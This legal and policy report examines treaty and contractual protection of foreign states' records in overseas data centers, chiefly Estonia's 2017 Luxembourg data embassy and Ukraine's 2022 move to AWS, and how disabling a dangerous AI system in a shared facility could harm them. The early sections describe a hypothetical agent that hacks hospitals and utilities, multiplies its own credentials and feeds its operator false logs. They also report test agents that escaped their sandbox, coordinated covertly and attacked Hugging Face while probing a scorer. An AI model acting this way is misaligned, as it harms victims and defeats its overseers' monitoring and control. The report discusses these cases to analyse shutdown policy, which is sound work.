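# Protection of foreign governments' data held in data centers abroad, and what it means for shutting down a dangerous AI system

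## How one data center can hold both a foreign state's records and a dangerous AI system

Some governments use data centers in other countries to run live public services or keep copies of official records, such as population and land registers. The law protects these records unevenly. Estonia's 2017 treaty with Luxembourg protects the data it keeps there, while Ukraine, which moved government data to foreign commercial clouds in 2022, relies mainly on contracts and general law. Commercial data centers also run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a government may one day need to stop one of them quickly. Doing so could mean cutting off power, network lines or machines that a foreign state's records depend on. How much harm that does, and which legal rules apply, depends a good deal on what the AI system and the records share inside the data center.

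### Data centers and their tenants

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses servers (computers that store data or run programs for users elsewhere) along with the power supply, backup batteries and generators, cooling and network lines they need. Some companies run one only for themselves. A European Union regulation, which covers sites with an installed computing power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, calls this an "enterprise" data center. Many other sites take tenants. In a colocation data center, according to the summary of the EU rules in Inside Energy & Environment (2024), the operator sells space and security, and customers install and manage their own equipment. Cloud companies rent out the computing itself, so the customer never handles a machine.

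The provider is the company that owns or runs the data center or the cloud service. One building may have two providers, since cloud companies often lease halls from a landlord. The guest state is the government that keeps its data abroad, and the host state is the country where the data center stands. A guest state can take up space in a data center in three ways.

A reserved room is a locked space for only one guest state. In *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*, Talmazan describes Estonia's site in Luxembourg as a room full of servers. Other tenants may fill the rest of such a building. Luxembourg made a similar agreement with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2022, and its text indicates where the protection ends. According to *Inviolability in the digital era* (Raab-Gray and Marelli, 2025), the agreement defines the protected data center as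 "the part of a facility" that hosts the organization's systems. The agreement's examples of equipment include racks, cabling and power distribution units, but not the generators, the cooling plant or the lines that feed the whole building.

Dedicated servers are machines in a commercial data center that serve only one guest state. Microsoft's *What is Azure dedicated hosts?* contrasts them with ordinary "multi-tenant" hardware, where several customers' programs run on one server. But according to Microsoft's documentation, dedicated hosts are in the same data centers as its other servers and use the same network and underlying storage. A ministry could therefore rent processors that nobody else uses and still have its register on a storage system that also holds other customers' files.

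In a shared cloud, the provider keeps many customers' data on the same machines and relies on software to separate it, so no particular rack belongs to the guest state.

The table shows the usual arrangement. A contract or treaty may improve on it, for instance by giving a reserved room its own cooling unit.

| What the guest state shares with other tenants | Reserved room | Dedicated servers | Shared cloud |
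|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incoming electricity and backup generators | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Network lines into the building | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Storage systems | No | Often | Yes |
| Servers | No | No | Yes |

### Why governments send records abroad

States usually store records abroad because they fear losing the originals. Talmazan traces Estonia's interest in storage abroad to the 2007 cyberattacks that shut down government websites and to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, which raised the question of what would happen to a state's data in a military crisis. Monaco covers only about three-quarters of a square mile, so a disaster that destroyed its main servers would probably also threaten any backup kept within the country.

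Storing the records abroad solves that problem but puts them under another state's laws and police. Estonia tested a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014 and decided that it offered too little control. It chose instead what is now called a data embassy, a site abroad where a guest state keeps data under special legal protection granted by the host state. The name is somewhat misleading, since a data embassy is not a diplomatic mission.

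The importance of a copy abroad also depends on events at home. While the original works, the copy is a backup, and the public may not notice if it is offline for a few days. If an invader or a fire has destroyed the original, the servers abroad hold the only proof of who the citizens are and who owns which house.

### AI systems that a government may have to stop

In this report, an AI system is dangerous when people have lost control of it and it may do grave harm. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) use the research organization RAND's definition of "loss of control", in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and the consequences are unintended and potentially catastrophic. They distinguish this from misuse by a person and from ordinary breakdowns because in both of those cases there is an owner whom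 a government can order to act.

The developer can often shut down a dangerous AI system without affecting the data center's other tenants. In June 2026, Anthropic cut off access to AI models after a "national security" order from the US government. Hogg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres* that Washington had switched off a model in three days. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that a bipartisan bill would require leading AI firms to install a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

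Colgan and colleagues describe how the developer's switch could fail. In their scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license gives the developer no operational control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates so many new credentials for itself that no complete list of its access exists. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The remaining option is to act on the hosting. Disabling means any act that stops an AI system through its hosting, from closing one customer's account to destroying the building. The acting state is the state that disables the system or orders someone else to do so, and it may be the host state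 or an outside state.

The colocation site in that scenario is a realistic choice. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run one are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than the places that could train one. A search for a runaway system could therefore lead to an unremarkable commercial building where a foreign ministry might also rent servers. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. Closing one building is unlikely to work against an agent that can copy itself to new machines faster than officials can find it.

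AI agents have already acted on infrastructure that their developer does not own. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had taken cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters, but the company did not yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11–13 and its first detection of suspicious activity to July 19. The independent evaluator METR then examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn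 how the test's automated scorer worked. METR relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to read the transcripts, so these figures are approximate. The models ran in OpenAI's own environment throughout, even while the agents were acting on Hugging Face's machines.

### Immunity and inviolability

A guest state might invoke immunity or inviolability against the acting state, and people often confuse the two. Immunity protects against courts and legal process. Inviolability is a duty not to enter, search, seize or interfere with something, and a duty to protect it.

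Raab-Gray and Marelli distinguish inviolability from immunity in two ways. Immunity applies only where there is some link to legal proceedings, while inviolability needs no such link. Inviolability also requires a state to protect the thing in question, as well as to refrain from interfering with it. If a creditor asks a court to seize a guest state's servers to pay off a debt, the guest state pleads immunity. If police officers unplug the same servers with no case before any court, immunity is of little help and the guest state needs inviolability. If a private gang is about to break in, the duty to protect may require the host state to send police to stop it.

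Raab-Gray and Marelli do not discuss AI, but the distinction between immunity and inviolability applies readily to an AI shutdown. Colgan and colleagues think that if private firms in the United States will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. A guest state whose servers fell under a court order could plead any immunity it had. Elsewhere, a minister might give the order, or the acting state might send soldiers or fire a missile without going to court. Inviolability is therefore the more important protection in an AI emergency, though it binds only those states that owe it to the guest state.

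How data is hosted affects what is inviolable. The law can protect a place (premises) or records (archives). Archives are a state's or mission's legally protected records in any form, including data. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that the part of a data center holding an organization's dedicated servers could count as its premises, but that a shared cloud could not. They think the data counts as archives either way. They admit that nobody has explicitly endorsed their argument about premises. Both work for the ICRC, which benefits from a generous reading of the law. Their subject is international organizations, so a state's data in a foreign commercial cloud needs its own analysis.

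### A population register and an AI system in one building

Suppose that a guest state keeps a copy of its population register in a commercial data center in the host state. A private firm leases capacity in the same building and runs an AI agent on it. The agent gets out of control in the way that Colgan and colleagues describe. Neither the firm nor the developer can stop it, it has no quick means of moving elsewhere, and the acting state decides to disable its hosting. The guest state has done nothing wrong and may not even know that the agent exists. The example has three versions:

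- With a reserved room, the register runs on separate machines behind a locked door, and the AI agent runs in another hall. The two have the building and its services in common: the electricity supply, the cooling and the network lines. Someone who knows the layout could remove every machine that the agent uses without opening the guest state's door.
- With dedicated servers, the register's machines may stand in the same hall as the agent's, perhaps in the next row. No program of the agent's runs on them, but both tenants may keep files on one storage system. The acting state needs the provider's help to tell which machine is whose.
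- With a shared cloud, the provider's software decides from moment to moment where each customer's work runs. Large AI models need specialized processors that a population register does not, so the two would probably meet in the storage and network systems more often than on a single server. An agent also uses ordinary rented machines for its errands, though, and one of those could be handling the register as well.

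There is no known case in which stopping an AI system cut off a foreign state's records. The nearest real event is Iran's drone attack on data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in early March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. According to the Free Press Journal, Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified the attacks by saying that the data centers supported US military and intelligence networks. The aim was therefore to hurt one group of users, but the effects were much wider. The strikes of March 1 knocked out or degraded more than 109 cloud services in the Emirates. Channels TV (2026) reported that during a further disruption in Bahrain later that month, reporters there could not access the government's portal for online procedures.

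Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that, by September, AWS had acknowledged it could not restore anything stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three "availability zones" in the Emirates. AWS spreads each region over several of these zones, which are groups of data centers that are supposed to fail independently of one another. In Bahrain, the damage reached more than one zone and exceeded what that design could withstand. Water that crews used against the fires caused part of the physical damage. Markovic mentions no foreign government's records among the losses.

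Most customers had moved elsewhere before the loss became final, using backups where they had them. Moving was harder for some public bodies. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, strict rules required many AWS customers, including local government agencies, to keep their data in their own countries.

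## The 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

Estonia keeps copies of its most important registers in a reserved room in Luxembourg, where a ten-article treaty protects them. The two prime ministers, Jüri Ratas and Xavier Bettel, signed it on June 20, 2017. It entered into force on May 16, 2018, according to *Välislepingu jõustumine* (2018), the official notice in Estonia's State Gazette, Riigi Teataja. No dispute under the treaty is publicly known, so what Luxembourg may do at the site has to be worked out from the wording.

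### From the 2007 cyberattacks to a treaty

When Estonia regained independence from the Soviet Union in 1991, officials had to establish who its citizens were and who owned which land. About 80,000 people had fled during the Second World War, and the Soviet authorities had confiscated property. Officials settled these questions from paper records, according to Estonian World's *Estonia to open the world’s first data embassy in Luxembourg*. For some registers, they could not do that today. According to the Estonian account in the OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*, the land register exists only in digital form, and only the digital version counts as evidence.

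Estonia was already storing backups in its embassies by the time of the 2007 cyberattacks, which took 58 websites offline at once but destroyed no data. After Russia annexed Crimea, the government's cloud policy called for Estonia to be able to run services abroad as well as store data there. According to Estonian World, the government considered two options, a site in a friendly country's data center or a "virtual embassy" in a private company's public cloud.

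Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* describes the 2014 trial of the cloud option. The team backed up the president's website on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and studied how to move government services elsewhere in a crisis and back afterwards. Microsoft reports that this was technically feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law. International law was much less clear. The team had wondered whether data in a cloud could have the same immunity as papers in a diplomatic pouch. Ian Walden, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, thought one could read the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that way, but doubted that a guest state could enforce it. Much would depend on whether the host state treated the servers like a consular post in practice.

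Laura Kask, then chief legal officer in the Estonian government's information office, told Microsoft that the country did not want to be the first to test the convention in court. The other reason for the agreement was the lack of control in a commercial cloud. Siim Sikkut, a government adviser on technology policy, told Estonian World that the state wanted jurisdiction over its data as well as control.

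The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on November 14, 2016, and the treaty seven months later. In September 2017 Luxembourg's government sent the treaty to its parliament in a bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). The foreign ministry's explanatory memorandum, attached to the bill, is the best available guide to how Luxembourg understood the agreement. Luxembourg wanted to become a "centre of trust" for data in Europe. It already hosted data centers for international organizations, but Estonia was the first foreign state to ask for one.

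The complete file on the bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2023), shows that Luxembourg's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, had no comment on the substance and complained mainly that the title was in English. The chamber approved the bill on November 14 by 58 votes to 2. That day Fernand Kartheiser, a member of parliament, proposed a motion asking the government to seek changes to the international conventions on relations between states, on the grounds that the drafters of the 1961 convention could not have anticipated digital developments. Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, ratified the treaty in 2018.

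### What Estonia keeps in Luxembourg

A factsheet from e-Estonia, the country's official showcase for its digital services, lists ten datasets that the government selected for the site at the start:

- the population register
- the identity documents register
- the land register
- the land cadastre, which records the boundaries of plots
- the business register
- the register of taxable persons
- the national pension insurance register
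- the treasury information system
- the e-file system of the courts
- the State Gazette, which contains the laws.

Some of these could be real-time copies and others periodic backups, depending on the dataset.

The room is in a data center owned by the Luxembourg state. Estonian World placed it in Betzdorf, in the east of the country. *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, on the government portal Luxembourg.public.lu, names LuxConnect as the operator and dates the hosting from 2018. It also describes the center as Tier IV, the highest level in a common classification of data centers. A Tier IV site has duplicate equipment and duplicate power and cooling routes, so that one breakdown does not interrupt the servers. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* reported that Estonia had no center of that standard at the time.

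In 2018, ERR News' *Data embassy bill passes first reading in Riigikogu* put the cost at about €2.2 million over five years, which is small for a state. Setting up the site would cost €1 million, and rent and data communications would average €236,000 a year. The European Union's regional development fund was to pay 85 percent.

Descriptions of what the site does have changed over time. During the approval of the treaty, a committee of Luxembourg's parliament thought the risk of an online attack fairly small because the center would have no link to the internet, according to its report in the Chambre des Députés file. The committee presumably meant that the site would receive its copies over a private line. The e-Estonia factsheet described live databases as a second phase, after the first registers had moved. The current page on e-Estonia describes the servers as able to run the most critical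 services as well as hold backups.

Cerulus and O'Regan (2026), in *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*, still describe the Luxembourg site as a backup, but they report that it will take on a larger role. Estonia is preparing to run its government's digital services from abroad if an enemy occupies the country or destroys its data centers. Tõnu Grünberg, one of the architects of the plan, told them that all essential services would have to remain fully operational, and that the move to the Luxembourg site and other places in Europe was under way. Estonia is also developing secure applications on Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own platform.

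If a shutdown briefly cut off a backup, Estonians might not notice. Once the room runs live services, they could notice a power cut within minutes, and cutting the network lines would do almost as much harm. The treaty probably needs no amendment for live services, since it covers "data and information systems" throughout, but it does not cover the copies and applications that Estonia places with commercial cloud companies or in other countries.

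### The room and the building around it

Article 1 defines "the data centre" and "the premises" separately. The data centre is the facility that hosts the systems, with associated components such as telecommunications. The premises are a dedicated space within a data center, which Luxembourg provides for Estonian data and equipment. The rule of inviolability in Article 3 and the duty to protect in Article 4 apply to the premises, not to the building as a whole.

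Estonia's protection therefore covers roughly its own premises. It does not extend to another tenant's hall or, on the ordinary meaning of the words, to a generator in the basement, the cooling plant or the cables under the street. Luxembourg's police could search the hall next door without Estonia's permission, and an official could switch off the generator without entering Estonia's premises.

Estonia would still have a complaint about the generator. Article 2 requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" for hosting Estonia's systems, and a server room without electricity or cooling would not meet that requirement. But this duty is closer to a landlord's obligation than to diplomatic protection. Its details are in the rental agreement that ministers of the two countries signed in October 2017, which, according to ERR News, covers technical requirements and financial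 obligations. That agreement presumably specifies any permitted downtime and any notice Luxembourg must give before it interrupts the power.

Estonia leases the data center space from the Luxembourg state. The treaty names the state's information technology agency, the Centre des technologies de l'information de l'État, as Luxembourg's responsible authority, and the memorandum describes the lease as a contract between the two countries. If the electricity fails, Estonia can therefore turn to another government under a treaty, whereas an ordinary customer would have to rely on its contract with a company.

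Article 4 requires Luxembourg to take "all appropriate measures" to protect the premises against intrusion or damage. Luxembourg meets this duty if it gives the site the same level of protection that it gives itself, so it does not guarantee that the servers will never be harmed. In the memorandum, the foreign ministry went a little further than the treaty's text and wrote that both the building and the rooms would meet NATO standards for physical security.

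Article 4 can cover damage that starts outside the room. If officials cut the cooling to the whole building and Estonia's machines overheated, Estonia could argue that Luxembourg had caused the damage it had promised to prevent. Luxembourg could reply that it had treated its own servers in the building the same way. That reply has some force because Article 4 measures Luxembourg's duty by what it does for itself, but it would not answer the complaint under Article 2.

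### Who may enter, and when Luxembourg may presume approval

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Requisition is the taking of property for public use. Attachment is seizure to secure a claim before a court has decided it, and execution is seizure to enforce a judgment. The article also bars Luxembourg officials, whether administrative, judicial, military or police, from entering without the prior approval of Estonia's authorized representative. Under Article 10, Estonia names this person to Luxembourg through diplomatic channels.

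The ban also covers anyone else "exercising any public authority" of Luxembourg. That probably includes a LuxConnect technician whom a minister has ordered to go in and pull out cables, so Luxembourg could not avoid Article 3 by sending the provider's staff instead of the police. It probably does not include a technician on a routine visit, which the lease presumably governs.

The next sentence of Article 3 makes an exception. Luxembourg is to presume Estonia's approval "in case of fire or other emergencies" that require immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Both conditions must be met. A slow leak that a plumber could repair next week would not qualify, because it does not require immediate measures. Nor would a sudden fall in the value of a company's data, which may require quick action but endangers nobody's safety.

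The memorandum mentions this exception without explaining where it came from. According to the memorandum, the treaty's privileges are largely modeled on the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but Article 22 of that convention has no emergency exception. Officials of the host state may enter an embassy only with the consent of the head of the mission, even during a fire. The nearest older model is Article 31 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, which lets the host state assume consent to enter a consulate "in case of fire or other disaster requiring prompt protective action".

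| | Diplomatic convention (1961) | Consular convention (1963) | Estonia–Luxembourg agreement (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space that officials may not enter freely | Premises of the mission | The part that the consulate uses exclusively for its work | The dedicated space for Estonia's systems |
| Entry in an emergency without express consent | No | Yes, in a fire or other disaster that needs prompt protective action | Yes, in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety |
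| Emergency exception for archives | No | No | No |

The drafters may also have drawn on host states' agreements with international organizations, which often include similar clauses. Luxembourg already hosted data centers for several of these organizations. The treaty's article on communications also appears to be borrowed from an older text. It lists magnetic tapes, diskettes and "still pictures" among the storage devices it protects, an unusual list for a server room built in 2018.

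The Estonian treaty's exception is in some ways broader than the one for consulates. "Emergencies" covers more than "disaster". An armed intruder in the building is certainly an emergency but might not be a disaster. The Estonian treaty also provides that approval "shall be presumed", while the consular convention provides that the host state "may" assume consent. Unlike the consular convention, the Estonian clause separately requires a danger to safety, but this narrows it only slightly, since it is enough that the emergency "could" be dangerous.

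The treaty leaves unclear whether the safety at risk has to be that of people in the room, people elsewhere in the building or the general public. A fire spreading from a neighboring hall toward Estonia's room should count under any sensible reading. It is much harder to say whether an emergency counts if the harm is far from the building, and whether a runaway AI system could qualify is a separate question.

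It is also unclear what happens if Luxembourg telephones Estonia's representative and the representative refuses. The word "presumed" suggests that the clause stands in for an answer that nobody has time to obtain, so a clear refusal would leave nothing to presume. Luxembourg could reply that the clause does not require officials to try to call first, and that a guest state should not be able to keep the fire brigade out while other tenants are in danger. The first reading better fits the ordinary meaning of "presume", but the second is more practical in a real fire, and a tribunal might well prefer it there. An express refusal would probably carry more weight the less the emergency resembled an ordinary fire.

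The presumption covers approval to enter, but the treaty does not list what officials may do once they are inside. The phrase "immediate protective measures" implies that they may do what the emergency requires, since otherwise there would be little point in letting them in. If a battery is burning, for example, they can put out the fire and disconnect the battery, but they cannot use the occasion to look for evidence in a tax case.

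### Equipment, archives and communications

Under Article 5, the equipment and licenses that Estonia installs in the premises are Estonian assets and have immunity from "every form of legal process", so a court could not order them handed over to a creditor or anyone else. The article covers only what Estonia has installed, so Luxembourg's own cooling units and cabling have no immunity under it, even if Estonia's servers cannot run without them.

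Under Article 6, everything that Estonia stores in the premises counts as its archives, which are inviolable. They are exempt from search, requisition, attachment and execution, as the room itself is. The article does not mention fire or other emergencies, so the registers stored there remain inviolable even when Luxembourg's firefighters enter on presumed approval.

In most emergencies, officials can follow both rules. Firefighters can work in the room without reading, copying or removing any data. The rules conflict when the only way to deal with the emergency also harms the archives, for example when water ruins the disks. One could argue that Estonia's presumed approval of the officials' entry must also cover the unavoidable results of their emergency work. One could also argue that it does not, because the drafters wrote an emergency exception for the room but did not repeat it for the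 archives four paragraphs later. The second argument is strong when officials deliberately search, copy or erase data. It is weaker for accidental damage during a genuine rescue, because it would make the exception in Article 3 nearly useless for fire, the one emergency the treaty names.

This also limits what Luxembourg could do in an emergency unrelated to fire. Even if officials had good reason to enter the room, Article 6 would give them no right to inspect Estonia's disks for anything dangerous without Estonia's actual consent.

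The treaty protects archives more narrowly in one respect than the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does. Article 24 of the convention makes a mission's archives inviolable "wherever they may be", while Article 6 of the treaty counts data as archives only if Estonia stores it in the premises. The treaty therefore protects a copy of the population register on a disk in the premises, but not a copy on a commercial cloud server elsewhere in Luxembourg. As Estonia spreads its systems over more sites, a growing share of them will depend on other rules for protection.

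The rest of Article 6 covers communications, and it reaches further beyond the room than any other part of the treaty. Luxembourg must treat the site's official communications as it treats those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia may use any code and encryption. Communications may not be subject to censorship or to "any restriction of any kind". If Luxembourg cut the network lines into the building, Estonia could argue that this severely restricted its communications, even though no official had entered the room or touched a disk.

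The words "of any kind" make it hard for Luxembourg to argue, as it probably would, that this clause is about censorship and confidentiality, which the same sentence mentions, and that a cut to the whole building is not aimed at Estonia's messages. Article 6 does provide for one sort of interruption. If force majeure cuts the site's communications, Luxembourg must give the site the same priority as diplomatic missions. The treaty defines force majeure as an unforeseeable event beyond the control of both countries. An accident with an excavator might qualify, but a deliberate order from a Luxembourg minister would not, because Luxembourg controls the order even if it did not control the event that prompted it.

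Article 1 defines force majeure as something that prevents a country from fulfilling "any or all" of its obligations, but the term appears again only in this rule about communications. The treaty has no general clause that excuses Luxembourg from its other duties in a crisis, so Luxembourg would have to rely on general international law for any wider excuse.

### Permitted use, disputes and termination

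Under Article 7, the premises may not be used for any purpose incompatible with the treaty or other rules of international law. Estonia could not sublet racks to a private AI company and extend its inviolability to those racks. Committee minutes in the Chambre des Députés file also record that private companies cannot have the privilege Estonia received.

If Estonia misused the room, Luxembourg would have a legitimate complaint, but the treaty does not automatically end the room's inviolability. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has a similar rule on the use of embassies, and a host state may not enter an embassy just because the diplomats have abused it. A tribunal would probably be cautious about giving Luxembourg more freedom than that. If another tenant were running an AI agent in another hall, Article 7 would not help Luxembourg, because Estonia would be using its own room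 as agreed.

Article 8 sets out how to settle disputes. International and European Union law govern the treaty, supplemented by Luxembourg law where it applies. If negotiation fails, either country can take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each country appoints one arbitrator within two months, and those two choose the third, who serves as president and must not be a national of either country. If the appointments are not complete after three months, either country can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make them.

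This procedure suits a disagreement over rent or a claim for damage, but it is far too slow to decide whether officials may enter the room in an emergency. The treaty does not provide for an emergency arbitrator and has no rule on provisional orders, although the tribunal may write its own procedure once appointed. In a crisis, the two governments would have to agree by telephone, or Luxembourg would have to act on its own reading of the treaty and defend it months later.

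Luxembourg also cannot end the protections quickly by withdrawing from the treaty. Article 10 allows either country to withdraw with 24 months' notice, but the protections continue to apply during that period. Under Article 9, the two countries can amend the treaty only if both agree in writing and complete their constitutional procedures. They could agree on special terms for AI emergencies in advance, but an amendment begun during an emergency is unlikely to be ready in time.

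After termination, Luxembourg may hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must protect the material as it would its own archives and release it only to a legal representative of Estonia.

Estonia had good reason to want such a clause, because an occupying power might install a government in Tallinn and send someone to collect the population register. Luxembourg would then keep everything safe until it decided who legally represented Estonia. The clause formally applies only after termination, but it fits the project's purpose, which is to preserve the records of a state that may temporarily be unable to represent itself. In that situation the room could hold the last complete copy, and Luxembourg might have no Estonian official to consult before interfering with the building's power supply.

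These duties bind only Estonia and Luxembourg. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not bind a state that has not consented to it, and Article 3 refers to the authorities "of Luxembourg". If a third country attacked the building or hacked its control systems, Estonia could not accuse that country of breaching the 2017 treaty. Estonia could ask whether Luxembourg had done enough to protect the premises under Article 4, but it would need some other rule against the attacker. Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham looks for such rules in diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).

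### Why the room is not Estonian territory

Officials and journalists have often described the site as a piece of Estonia. Luxembourg's portal, Luxembourg.public.lu, calls data embassies "sovereign territory of the country that owns the data". Sikkut told Estonian World that physical embassies are Estonia's sovereign territory under the Vienna Convention and that the aim was to extend that concept to data centers.

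This is wrong about both embassies and the server room. An embassy stands on the host state's territory, but the host's officials may not enter it without consent. In a 2017 memorandum to the Chambre des Députés, Luxembourg's foreign ministry wrote that the data center is not an embassy, either legally or diplomatically. It added that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to the agreement, although the convention inspired many of the agreement's privileges.

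The treaty's text supports the ministry, because several of its terms would make no sense if the room were Estonian soil. Estonia pays rent for the room, and Luxembourg must protect it from intrusion and damage "within the territory of Luxembourg". Luxembourg's law supplements the treaty, and either country can end the arrangement with two years' notice. In the preamble, the two countries also call the Vienna Convention "not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data, which is why they needed a separate treaty.

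The abstract on Legal Theory Blog describes a unique treaty regime that "assigns diplomatic status" to the data center. That is a fair summary if it means that the two countries copied particular diplomatic protections into their agreement, but misleading if it suggests that the site has every protection of an embassy. Estonia itself, through e-Estonia, describes the site as "not an embassy in the traditional diplomatic sense".

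If the room were an embassy, Luxembourg could not presume approval to enter it during a fire. Because the Vienna Convention does not apply, Estonia cannot use the convention's stricter rule to cancel the exception in Article 3. According to the memorandum, the treaty also gives no privileges or immunities to people, so an Estonian engineer who works on the servers has no immunity under it from arrest or from Luxembourg's courts, although the servers themselves are immune from legal process. Luxembourg keeps its ordinary powers over the rest of the building, including the halls where other tenants run their systems.

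## Ukraine's move to foreign commercial clouds in 2022

Ukraine had no agreement like Estonia's when Russia invaded on February 24, 2022. Within days, Ukrainian officials were preparing to copy government registers to Amazon Web Services, and by early 2025 they had moved more than 100 state registers and other systems to the cloud. Neither the service contracts nor Ukraine's rules bind the countries where the servers are located.

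### The storage rule and its wartime exceptions

Before the war, Ukrainian law required officials to keep certain government data and some private data on servers inside the country. According to Amazon, parliament changed this a week before the invasion by passing a law on cloud services. *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (dev.ua, 2025) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, also credited that law with allowing registers to be moved abroad.

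The law's text does not support this. The Verkhovna Rada adopted *Про хмарні послуги* ("On cloud services") on February 17, 2022, and it sets rules for public bodies that buy cloud services. Article 11 forbids them to use clouds or data centers abroad for state secrets, information marked for official use, or state registers created by statute, which include most of the main registers. The law took effect six months after its publication on March 16, so it was not in force when the migration began.

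The permission came in March. On March 12, the cabinet's Resolution 263 allowed state and local authorities to place their systems in clouds outside Ukraine, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*. Parliament followed on March 15 with Law 2130-IX, the Verkhovna Rada's *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем*, which amends several laws on state information systems. As the text stood in November 2023, it let public bodies:

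- sign contracts with foreign cloud companies for the technical administration of registers
- store encrypted backups on physical media abroad, including in Ukraine's embassies
- move state data and backups to foreign clouds and data centers
- run live public registers there.

These permissions last until six months after martial law ends, by which time authorities must have their systems, backups and registers back on Ukrainian territory. The law prohibits hosting in occupied parts of Ukraine, states that parliament has declared aggressors, states under Ukrainian sanctions, and members of customs and military unions with any of these states. Transparency International Ukraine gives Belarus, Armenia and Tajikistan as examples.

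The official gazette did not publish the March law until June 30, four months into the war, and the law took effect the next day. Until then, the permission rested on a cabinet resolution that came two weeks into the war. Unless another wartime order covered them, the first copies may have left the country before Ukrainian law clearly allowed it.

The two statutes also contradict each other. The March law probably prevails for now, because parliament adopted it later and wrote it specifically for the war. Once its permission expires, the cloud law's ban will apply in full.

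On December 30, 2022, the Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine repealed parts of its March resolution and issued more detailed rules in Resolution 1500, *Деякі питання забезпечення функціонування державних інформаційних ресурсів* (2022). A ministry may sign a contract for storage abroad only with the approval of the Security Service of Ukraine, which has ten working days to answer. State secrets and official-use information must stay in Ukraine. The provider must have proof that it meets international security standards. The ministry must also report the data center's address to the state agency for communications security, so the Ukrainian government should know where its registers are even though the public does not.

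### From a lunch in London to the cloud

Liam Maxwell, who led AWS's work with governments, had dealt with Ukraine for years before the invasion. On February 24 he had lunch with Ukraine's ambassador, Vadym Prystaiko, at the embassy in London. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*, they wrote a list of the most essential data by hand. It included the population register, land and property records, tax and bank records, education registers and anti-corruption databases.

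AWS then sent Snowballs, rugged storage devices about the size of a suitcase. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reported that three of them, each with a capacity of up to 80 terabytes, traveled from Dublin through Poland. According to Amazon's chronology, a set of devices reached Kraków on Saturday morning, two days after the lunch, and arrived at their destinations in Ukraine that night and early on Sunday. AWS engineers worked remotely with Ukrainian technicians to copy data from government servers.

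Accounts of the last stage are less clear. The Los Angeles Times reported that much of the data went to the cloud over secure networks and that the devices, loaded with encrypted data, went back to Amazon. But Maxwell, citing security, declined to tell The Stack whether anyone had physically taken the devices out of the country again.

Neither account identifies the AWS regions that received the data. This secrecy makes sense in a war, but it could be a problem in an AI emergency. An acting state about to cut off a commercial data center may not know that a Ukrainian register is inside, and only the provider or Ukraine could tell it.

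Amazon puts the total at more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. Three devices could have carried at most 240 terabytes at a time, less than 3 percent of the total, so almost all the data must have gone over networks, on later trips or on other devices. Much of the data does not belong to the government, since the total covers 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies as well as 42 government authorities. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank, transferred 4 petabytes in less than 45 days. If Amazon's figure includes the bank, the government's share could be little more than half.

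Some of the systems that moved were in active use. AWS helped the State Land Cadastre build an automated service that lets people look up a property's size and location, and students used the education ministry's records to prove their degrees when they applied for jobs.

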